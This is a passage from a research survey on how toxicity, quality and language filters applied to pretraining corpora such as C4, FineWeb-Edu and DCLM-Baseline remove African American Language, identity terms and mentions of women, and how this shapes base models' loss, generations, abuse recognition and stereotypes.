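FineWeb-Edu, a large open corpus, consists of web pages selected by a classifier for educational value. A large language model first rates sample pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learns to reproduce the ratings using little enough compute to run over the whole web. The developer then keeps pages above a cutoff, typically 3. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much these scores depend on style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. On 100 pages chosen for large changes in score, human raters using the same criteria averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model, so part of the problem lies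 in the ratings the small classifier learned from.

This is a counterfactual test of style. Rewriting AAL pages in SAE and counting how many cross the cutoff would measure a dialect penalty in the same way. The five audits instead compared texts that already differed in subject, length and source, so they provide only limited evidence about the effects of dialect or identity terms themselves.

The classifier behind another open corpus, DCLM-Baseline, selects text more like a chatbot's answers. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models on differently filtered versions of one crawl, using the same training recipe. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, ranged from 35% to 44% depending only on the filtering model. A simple classifier using pairs of neighboring words did best. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model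 Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), this classifier's positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and responses for training assistants, and from the top-voted answers on ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The negative examples were random web pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that many of them were well formed. Labeling them all low quality avoided the need for people to judge them. A page therefore scores well if it reads more like an answer to a question than the average web page does. That should favor an assistant's register before any annotator has compared two chatbot responses. A transcript of two friends talking would have no such advantage, however natural the language. These are inferences from the classifier's training examples, not from a measurement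 of the register of the pages it kept.

### What C4's blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the blocklist, so they could see exactly which documents the list had removed. They searched for 22 patterns of identity terms and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each term $t$ and removal:

$$\text{PMI}(t, \text{removed}) = \log \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid t)}{P(\text{removed})}.$$

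A PMI of zero means that filtering removed documents containing the term at the average rate, and a positive value means that it removed them at a higher rate. The terms "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual" had the highest values, above the terms for race and ethnicity.

"Heterosexual" is an unexpected word on that list, because it was slightly more common in harmless text than in toxic text in the Wikipedia comments on which Jigsaw trained its classifiers. Its high value here suggests a different mechanism, in which the filter removes pages about sexuality of any kind because they are likely to contain a listed word such as "sex". The filter probably still harms gay people more. Several of the removed documents concerned same-sex relationships and marriage, and the term "same-sex" includes a listed word, while a page about a wedding between a man and a woman doesn't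 need one.

In a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", Dodge and colleagues judged 22% and 36% respectively to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the removed pages with these words were therefore the kind of material the list was meant to remove. But the harmless share was still large, and a blocklist has no cutoff that a developer could relax to keep those pages. The list appeared less accurate in a broader sample of 100,000 removed documents. Dodge and colleagues sorted these by vocabulary into 50 clusters and found that only 16, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care.

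### Dialect, and the trouble with detecting it

To identify dialect, Dodge and colleagues used the Blodgett estimator, as the Twitter studies had, and assigned each document to the most probable of four categories. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labeled AAL and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for white-aligned English and 7.2% for the remaining category.

The effect on a group's share of the corpus depends on both its own removal rate and everyone else's. If the group starts with a share $s$, and the filter removes a fraction $r_g$ of its documents and $r_o$ of all others, its new share is

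$$s' = \frac{s(1-r_g)}{s(1-r_g) + (1-s)(1-r_o)}.$$

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, supply the numbers for C4. With the same estimator, they counted 447,032 AAL documents among the 395 million in the version without the blocklist, and 280,604 among the 365 million in the final corpus. That makes $r_g$ 37%, somewhat below the 42% in the earlier audit, and $r_o$ 7.6%. The starting share is 0.113%, so

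$$s' = \frac{0.00113 \times 0.628}{0.00113 \times 0.628 + 0.99887 \times 0.924} \approx 0.00077,$$

or 0.077%. The blocklist cut the number of AAL documents by 37% and their share by 32%. The share fell less because the rest of the corpus shrank too.

For a small group, filtering multiplies its share by about $(1-r_g)/(1-r_o)$, which is 0.68 here. The factors from successive filters multiply, so a second filter with the same unequal effect would leave 46% of the original share. A filter that removed half of every group's documents would leave the share unchanged, but the model would train on half as many AAL documents.

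Deas and colleagues repeated the count for 12 corpora. The share labeled AAL was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which its makers distribute with little filtering, and 0.12% in both RefinedWeb and Dolma. It was 0.03% in FineWeb, 0.01% in DCLM-Baseline and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. These corpora also draw on different sources, so most of the comparisons are weak evidence about any one filter. The exception is FineWeb-Edu, which is a filtered subset of FineWeb. By the published document counts, the educational filter kept about one FineWeb document in 27. It kept only about one in 800 of the documents labeled AAL, an estimate scaled up from Deas and colleagues' sample of FineWeb.

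It would be easy to read these figures as a dialect penalty, but they depend on the estimator, and Deas and colleagues found that it works poorly on web pages. They asked three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics to read 1,054 texts from C4 with and without the blocklist. The readers looked for identifiable AAL features, and found them less often the more confident the estimator was:

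| Estimated probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Texts in which readers found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The readers confirmed about 42% of the texts as AAL, weighted by the number of documents in each range. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, and at least one was in Hawaiian Creole. The estimator was trained on tweets, and its scores for web pages seem to depend on vocabulary associated with hip-hop. The check also leaves out most of the documents in the reported totals. The five ranges contain about 60,000 documents, while the total for C4 is over 280,000, because a document could count as AAL with a probability below 0.5 if the other categories scored lower.

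The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with real AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others were forum posts or came from corporate accounts imitating the dialect to sell something. The removal rates of 37% and 42% therefore describe a mixture of ordinary AAL, rap lyrics, spam and imitation. Lyrics probably contain more listed words than most writing, so the rate for ordinary AAL could be much lower.

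The blocklist may also have removed some text that AAL speakers would not want kept. The readers rated texts from the unfiltered version as inappropriate for a chatbot to generate, or as reinforcing stereotypes, more often than texts that survived the blocklist. Among the surviving texts, the rates were still 28.9% and 24.5%, respectively. These ratings are not very reliable, because the readers agreed only slightly on the first and no more than expected by chance on the second. Still, a developer who dropped the blocklist would recover caricatures of AAL along with authentic AAL.

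Deas and colleagues also looked for 17 grammatical constructions in the documents labeled AAL, including the habitual "be" of "He be driving". All of them were less frequent after the blocklist was applied. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", went from the most frequent construction to far down the ranking. The blocklist matches rude words rather than grammar, so these changes must be a side effect of which documents used those words. The AAL that remains is therefore rarer and differs in grammar from the AAL in the original crawl.

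Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters other than the blocklist, covering language identification, toxicity and quality, on texts from RedPajama-v2. Half the texts had an estimated probability of at least 0.8 of being AAL, and the other half had at least that probability of being white-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL texts lower average scores. This is the broadest evidence that filters penalize AAL, but many of the texts labeled AAL may not be AAL. The readers had found AAL features in fewer than a third of the C4 texts that met the same threshold. The texts labeled AAL were also about a third shorter on average, which could explain some of the difference, because many quality classifiers give short texts lower scores.

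Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference text. If formal prose in the reference set were the main source of the penalty, these filters should have been among the worst. Lucy and colleagues found that their own Wikipedia-trained classifier gave high scores to websites about music, which may explain this. If many of the texts labeled AAL were really about rappers, a classifier that favors writing about musicians would keep them.

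A separate test compared how the filters scored AAL from transcribed conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Most filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 of the 16 scored tweets above lyrics. The test had no matching SAE texts, so it measures the effect of genre, not dialect. Deas and colleagues take the results as a sign that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of natural AAL conversation are scarce online. They add that developers have little incentive to notice the loss. Li and colleagues chose their filter by how well the resulting models did on benchmarks, and such benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAL.

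### Subject, place and occupation in quality scores

School newspapers avoid some of these problems because the genre is the same everywhere and each school's location is known. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high schools and scored them with their copy of GPT-3's quality classifier. For the 968 schools with the necessary data, they related each school's average score to its size and surroundings.

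Papers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, the model predicts that papers from a wholly urban county score 6.9 percentage points higher than those from a wholly rural one, and that doubling local home values adds one point. Together, the factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial makeup of each school to their regression, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had small negative coefficients that were not statistically significant. The share of Asian students had a significant positive coefficient, which may partly reflect local wealth. These results can be consistent with the lower scores that 13 filters gave to AAL, because students writing for a school paper, often with a teacher checking the copy, probably write mostly in SAE whatever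 they speak at home. The results suggest that a quality classifier of this kind responds weakly, if at all, to the race of authors who write in newspaper style.

Subject had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length added about 9 points, and using "I" or "you" subtracted 5. An article about Colin Kaepernick, the football player who knelt during the national anthem to protest police brutality and racial inequality, scored 0.99, while a cheerful interview with a graduating student scored 0.001. The Kaepernick article scored this high even though it named race, so the classifier does not penalize text merely for mentioning a group. It would remove identity terms more often when they appear in diaries, personal blogs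 and chat than in news reports.

The scores also matched other measures of quality only weakly. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the quality score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended far more on the assigned question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays about whether students should learn ideas or facts averaged 0.04.

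Lucy and colleagues tested a wider range of filters on a wider range of authors. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the owners wrote about themselves, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Five filters compared text with a reference set, four identified English, and one applied simple rules about length, repetition, symbols and common words. For most filters, the researchers simulated dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring tenth.

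In the mild cut, the GPT-3-style classifier removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. The Wikipedia-trained classifier removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 19% of those by people who called themselves "mama". In the severe cut, the GPT-3-style classifier kept 38% of pages by correspondents. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations tended to score higher, though the relationship was weak.

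Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender, because people seldom state them on such pages and guessing would risk errors. A few religious identities do appear among the self-descriptions, and they fared well. In the severe cut, one of the filters for English kept 32% of pages by self-described Christians and 31% of those by self-described Catholics. The rule-based filter removed only 16% of pages by self-described atheists, compared with more than a quarter of all pages. These filters do not measure toxicity, and nothing in the results suggests that they penalize religious identity.

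Individuals' pages survived more often than organizations' pages under all ten filters, usually even when the topic was the same. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations have money for editors. Company pages were shorter and more repetitive. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that quality filters simply reward formal, professional English. Gururangan and colleagues did find a penalty for "I" and "you", but that was among opinion pieces in school newspapers, while in a sample of the whole web the alternatives to a personal blog include product listings.

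Filters meant only to keep English text also had unequal effects. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names of people, places or products that the software did not recognize as English. English filters were also among those that gave lower scores to texts labeled AAL. C4 used a strict threshold, keeping only documents that its language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English.

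### Mentions of women and men

The most recent of the five audits examined the people whom web pages mention. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples from a crawl of August 2024, each with about 100,000 documents, and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people. They grouped the people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then measured what share of each group's mentions seven filters removed:

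| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
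| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. But HateBase removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women, and Perspective removed mentions of post-colonial women and both groups of men at similar rates. The two quality classifiers removed more mentions of men than of women, whatever their origin.

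Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasize the harm to women, and the first five filters support them on the direction of the effect. However, C4's blocklist lowers women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% before filtering to 21.2% at the table's rates, while the quality classifier trained on OpenWebText raises it to 24.7%. A pipeline that used both would probably end up with a larger share of women's mentions than the crawl had. The quality classifiers in this audit were small, so a commercial developer's might behave differently.

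The filters removed more mentions of women than of men partly because they caught pornography, which most developers want to remove. The words that C4's blocklist matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", and the most common occupation among Western women in sentences flagged by the lists and toxicity classifiers was pornographic actor. HateBase mainly matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", and a list that flags "married to" will remove many harmless sentences. Its matches on "slave" and "blacks" may also explain why it was the only one of the first five filters to remove more mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people for both men and women.

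The quality classifiers may have kept text about women for reasons unrelated to gender. The women in the samples were mostly actors, singers and writers, while politicians ranked higher among the men. Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-trained classifier gave high scores to sites about film and music, but low scores to pages by women who introduced themselves as mothers. These results are compatible because text about famous women is very different from what women write about their own lives. An audit of names in the news cannot show whose own writing survives filtering, and this one did not directly test words like "gay" or "Muslim".

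Stranisci and Hardmeier also checked whether quality filtering removes harmful text. Sentences flagged by a word list or toxicity classifier became more common after filtering. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of the flagged ones, and the OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones. A developer who wants less abuse in the corpus therefore still needs a separate filter for it, which brings false positives. The choice of classifier matters here too, since Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

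### What developers disclose

Researchers can't connect a filter to a reward model without knowing which filters the developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, and found that developers had become less open about their filtering. C4's makers published enough for outsiders to rebuild the corpus with and without the blocklist, which made the first audit possible. The survey lists Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 among the models whose reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful content out of the pretraining data. Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without identifying them. Dolma, an open corpus, is one of the exceptions. Its makers released their tools and checked their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

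The survey covers reports up to about the end of 2024. For 2025 and 2026, the detailed accounts come from open projects, which reuse the same few classifiers across corpora. The Apertus developers published the cutoff for their toxicity filter and the languages it covers. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports using DCLM's classifier unchanged, alongside a new one trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes experiments with a classifier trained on the same OpenHermes and ELI5 examples as DCLM's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers used quality classifiers. If one of these classifiers penalizes a dialect, the penalty would affect many corpora, and models from different developers could share a bias for that reason alone.

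Outsiders need to know more than which classifier a developer used. Lucy and colleagues point out that developers apply filters in sequence, while audits usually test them one at a time. An early filter changes what a later one sees, because it has already removed any document that both would reject. The most useful disclosure would be a count of documents before and after each step, with the removed text or a random sample of it. Researchers could then have AAL speakers read the sample instead of relying on an estimator built for tweets.

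The gap in disclosure makes it harder to trace a reward model's behavior to data filtering. Skywork-Reward-V2, which the Apertus developers used to align their model, is built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Li and colleagues note that the Llama training sets are not public and are documented only in broad terms. A researcher who found that Skywork-Reward-V2 gives lower scores to AAL could examine the model's weights, but could not look up how much AAL Meta's filters had removed.

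## What filtering changes in the base model

When a filter removes pages that mention gay people, it can affect what a model learns about the word "gay" in three ways. The model sees fewer examples of the word. The remaining examples may come from a narrower range of contexts, such as many news reports but few diaries. The model also has fewer examples for learning to distinguish abuse from neutral use, because the filter has removed much of the abuse. All three effects could also apply to the vocabulary and grammar of AAL.

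Toxicity filtering could leave the base model with either better or worse associations for a group. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages that mention gay people, 400 of them hostile, and a filter removes 75% of the hostile pages and 25% of the harmless ones. The remaining 100 hostile and 450 harmless pages give the model 45% fewer pages that mention gay people and 75% fewer examples of abuse, but the hostile share has fallen from 40% to 18%. This share falls whenever the filter removes hostile pages at a higher rate than harmless ones, so even a filter with many false positives can lower it. False positives seem to be common. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they judged, though the sample was weighted toward disputed cases.

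A quality classifier could instead raise the share of hostile text. In the audit of names in web text, the two quality classifiers kept a higher proportion of sentences flagged as toxic than of other sentences.

### Predicting text by and about minority groups

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, varied the filter directly. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, which already lacked the pages its blocklist had removed. They trained three more on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a cutoff on Perspective API. They then measured each model's loss on new text. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss is

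$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

which is lower the more probability the model gives to each token $w_i$ that actually comes next.

| Perspective cutoff | C4 documents kept | Loss, least toxic documents | Loss, most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

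These cutoffs are strict. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, and even the mildest cutoff removes 15% of the corpus, three times the share that the Apertus developers removed. With the strictest cutoff, the typical probability of the correct next token fell to 41% of its former value on the most toxic documents and to 84% on the least toxic. Training on less text could explain the drop on the least toxic documents, but it can hardly explain the larger drop on the most toxic ones.

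Welbl and colleagues then compared how much filtering raised the loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people and on tweets in AAL and white-aligned English. The loss rose more for sentences about actresses than about male actors, more for marginalized ethnic groups than for European Americans, and more for AAL than for white-aligned English. The unfiltered model had predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group (a loss of 3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans), yet the loss rose most for this group. So filtering can create a new disadvantage. For AAL it widened an existing one, since the unfiltered model's loss was already higher on AAL tweets (5.53) than on white-aligned tweets (4.77).

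Differences in toxicity scores could also explain the dialect result. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAL tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones, and filtering raises the loss most on text that Perspective scores as toxic. Some of the high-scoring AAL tweets may really have been rude, but others were probably false positives. If so, the filter had also removed similar harmless text from the corpus.

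Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, used more closely matched tweets. They compared AAL tweets with white-aligned English equivalents that had the same meaning, so a difference in subject could not explain their results. They tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Only one trains the model itself on filtered data, by fine-tuning it on forum comments that annotators had labeled non-toxic. The other three leave GPT-2's weights unchanged and use a second model, trained on toxicity labels, to steer its output or choose among several outputs.

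The paper's most striking results are increases in perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) under steering methods, so they don't measure the effect of filtering a pretraining corpus. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state while it generates text. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with minority identity terms. Another, GeDi, combines GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. Without GeDi, perplexity on AAL was about three times as high as on white-aligned English, and at GeDi's strongest tested setting it was almost 400 times as high.

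The fine-tuning result is more relevant to pretraining filters. Xu and colleagues report that stronger detoxification widened the gap between AAL and white-aligned English for every technique, including fine-tuning. But GPT-2 had already learned from ordinary web text, so the experiment shows what a model can lose late in training, not what it fails to learn from a filtered corpus. The model was also fine-tuned on comments but tested on tweets. If AAL tweets are less like forum comments than white-aligned tweets are, fine-tuning on any comments could have widened the gap. Comparing this model with one fine-tuned on a random sample of the same comments, including toxic ones, would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of fine-tuning on comments.

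The best evidence on quality filters comes from Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. They trained small models on equal amounts of text from seven corpora, including FineWeb and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. Comparing these two nearly isolates the effect of a filter. The two models had nearly the same perplexity on Wikipedia articles, 44.6 for FineWeb and 45.4 for FineWeb-Edu. On Paloma, a benchmark that mixes many sources, including Twitter and Reddit, perplexity was 54.3 for FineWeb and 66.3 for FineWeb-Edu.

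An educational filter therefore seems to raise a model's perplexity only slightly on encyclopedic text and much more on varied text. This is not true of every quality filter. DCLM-Baseline is also heavily filtered, but the model trained on it had a perplexity of 42.2 on Paloma, the lowest for any single corpus. Its classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles answers to questions, which is common on Reddit and Stack Exchange, two of the sites included in Paloma. DCLM's text extraction also leaves distinctive line breaks, so formatting may have affected the comparison too.

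Small differences in loss can hide large effects. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that works on a finished model's output. If the filter lets through at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of any kind of document, the loss on a document of $n$ tokens rises by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}.$$

Suppose such a filter rejects 99% of documents that mention gay people and accepts everything else. The model becomes about a hundred times less likely to produce a given 500-token document about a gay couple, but its loss on that document rises by at most $\ln(100)/500 \approx 0.009$, because the one-time penalty is averaged over 500 tokens. An increase that small would be easy to overlook. Filtering the training corpus isn't exactly the same, but Welbl and colleagues argue that the problem carries over. A small gap in loss therefore doesn't rule out harm to a group, though a large gap is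 good evidence of it.

### What filtered models write

A model's output can reveal its training corpus. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell passages from RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu apart, with 89.8% accuracy. They then generated text with three base models, each pretrained on a different one of these corpora and given only a first token. The classifier identified the right corpus for 89.2% of these texts, so the differences it detects between the corpora carried over to the models almost completely.

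Much of what the classifier detects, such as formatting, is unrelated to social groups. In a simpler test with only C4 and FineWeb, removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 72.4%. A classifier that used only word counts reached 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Mansour and Heckel called these traces "bias" in an earlier version of the paper, but switched to "fingerprints" so that readers would not think they meant prejudice about gender or race. Their result makes it likely that a model trained on very little AAL will also write very little of it, but they did not test this.

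Welbl and colleagues looked at identity terms in generated text. They had their models continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. Of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% for the model trained with the strictest filter. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

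The 30.2% is a share of the filtered model's flagged continuations, not of all its output, and filtering made flagged continuations much rarer. The share could therefore rise sevenfold even if the model didn't mention gay people more often. For example, if the standard model produced 1,000 flagged continuations, 41 of them with "gay", and filtering prevented 864 of the others, 136 would remain. The same 41 would then make up about 30% of the flagged continuations.

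The published figures don't show whether this accounts for the whole rise. Welbl and colleagues report how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was flagged. With the strictest filter, this fell from 87% to 41% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 17% for other prompts. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being flagged, flagged continuations became three to four times rarer, not seven. Prompts differ, so the real drop could be larger, but the filtered model may instead have written more flagged continuations with "gay" than the standard one. The published figures don't include the share of all the filtered model's continuations that contained the word. For the standard model this share was 0.7%, so a continuation with "gay" was about six times as likely to be flagged as the average one.

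When developers use Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the model, the filter removes the abuse that Perspective recognizes, and a growing share of what Perspective still flags is harmless. One of the researchers checked 50 random flagged continuations and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false positives and the rest to be unclear. One continuation with a score of 0.80 recommended a capital city for a gay and lesbian weekend break. A developer who responded to such scores by filtering more strictly would mostly remove harmless text like this.

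Human raters also disagreed with Perspective about whether the strictly filtered model responded more abusively to tweets in AAL than to tweets in white-aligned English. The probability that Perspective flagged at least one continuation was 22% after tweets in AAL and 14% after tweets in white-aligned English. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the continuations an average toxicity of 0.02 after AAL and 0.04 after white-aligned English, which is no real difference given the sample size.

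### Recognizing abuse

A model that has seen little abuse may be worse at recognizing it. Welbl and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they trained a simple toxicity classifier on each model's internal representations. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it finds with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, fell from 0.78 for the standard model to 0.73 for the strictly filtered one.

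Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) studied the question on a larger scale in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered versions of the Pile, which combines web pages with books, papers, code and other sources, and of C4 without the blocklist. Their Perspective cutoffs ranged from 0.95, which kept 98% of C4, to 0.3, which kept 61%. Removing more of the toxic text made the models generate less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it. An inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents, gave the best results on every identification test.

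Before each identification test, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labeled examples for that test, but this did not make up for what the filter had removed. The smaller amount of data does not seem to be the reason, since filtering for quality improved identification by about 2%, and scores were still rising when that filter had removed more than half of the corpus.

Quality filtering also made the models generate more toxic text. That fits the finding that quality classifiers keep flagged sentences at a higher rate. Longpre and colleagues give the example of books, which scored high on quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents also increased toxic generation.

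The identification scores combine missed abuse with false positives, so they can't show whether models mistake harmless identity terms for abuse. Testing this would require counting false positives for each group, in models trained with and without filtering.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* proposes a mechanism for the loss of recognition. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions in its internal space. The paper defines the entanglement of feature $i$ as its greatest overlap with any other feature,

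$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's direction, a vector of length one. A value of 0 means that the feature has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it brought it down toward their average of about 0.8.

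If the same happened to identity terms, a filter that made neutral mentions of "gay" rare could make the model's representation of the word overlap more with other concepts, such as sex or insults. This is speculation, because the researchers tested artificial sequences and then toxicity itself, not the names of groups.

The toxicity experiment used 1-billion-parameter models trained on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total, depending on the model. Fixing the amount of C4 was a good choice because it gave every model the same amount of clean text. Linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of the model with 25% 4chan text were about one percentage point better at recognizing toxic statements than those trained on the model with none, a small gain for so much added 4chan text.

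Adding 4chan text to the pretraining data had a much larger effect on later training. Before any detoxification, the model with 10% 4chan text produced more toxic continuations of prompts about demographic groups than the model with none, with average toxicity scores of 49.5 and 41.4 out of 100. After training on preference pairs with DPO, the 10% model was the less toxic of the two, scoring 27.5 compared with 38.9. The model with 20% 4chan text scored 29.3 after DPO, slightly higher than the 10% model.

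This is evidence that removing all toxic text can make a model harder to detoxify. It doesn't show that the model treats the groups more fairly, because Perspective assigned the scores, and it overrates the toxicity of harmless sentences that name certain groups. A model that learned to avoid naming those groups would also have scored lower. Adding 4chan also differs from leaving out a filter, because an unfiltered crawl would include harmless pages that the filter wrongly removes, such as sex education leaflets, and 4chan has few of those.

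### Stereotypes

Filtering can reduce a model's bias about social groups. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words, with and without the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers had labeled toxic or hateful. They measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one. Removing the toxic sentences reduced this bias significantly and slightly harmed the model's language ability. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences did as much harm but reduced bias less, so the benefit depended on which sentences were removed.

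Trhlik and colleagues also had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences in inoffensive language while keeping their meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have added the larger model's own biases. It is also possible that the stereotypes were in the meaning of the sentences, which the rewriting was supposed to preserve.

These results don't contradict those of Welbl and colleagues, because a filtered model can be worse at predicting text about a group and still show fewer stereotypes about it. A lower stereotype score also doesn't guarantee that the model represents a group's name as harmless. A model that associates every sentence about gay men with abuse can still rate a stereotypical sentence and its opposite as equally likely. Trhlik and colleagues recommend checking such findings on larger models, because the ones tested were small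 and, like the older model BERT, learned mainly by filling in missing words.

### Larger models and later training

The experiments on toxicity filtering used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a filter's effect can depend on model size. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of several sizes on a sample of raw web crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions than with the raw sample. From 330 million parameters upward, the raw sample gave the lowest loss if training went on long enough, even though all the test text came from filtered or synthetic corpora.

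Mohri and colleagues estimate that an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens would become the better choice only at about $10^{30}$ operations of training compute, far beyond current training runs. Developers therefore still have a reason to filter. The result suggests that a large model can learn from rare or messy text that would only make a small one worse, so the losses on AAL in small models may not be the same size in larger ones. The experiment did not measure loss on AAL or on text about particular groups.

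Differences between base models can also stay hidden until preference training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of what the model had already seen. After identical instruction tuning, all six scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The researchers then trained all six identically with DPO. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished on educational web text, but by 24.0 points in the copy that had finished on text about unsafe requests and how to correct them.

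If identity terms behave the same way, two base models could score similarly on ordinary benchmarks and still learn different things from the same preference data. But the experiment also directly compared two quality filters by finishing one copy on FineWeb-Edu and another on DCLM-Baseline, and Lu and colleagues found that choosing DCLM gave little or no protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that filtering out discussion of AI brought only marginal gains to models that had also trained on added positive examples. In both cases, the text the developers added had more influence than the filter.

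## How a reward model takes on the leanings of its base model

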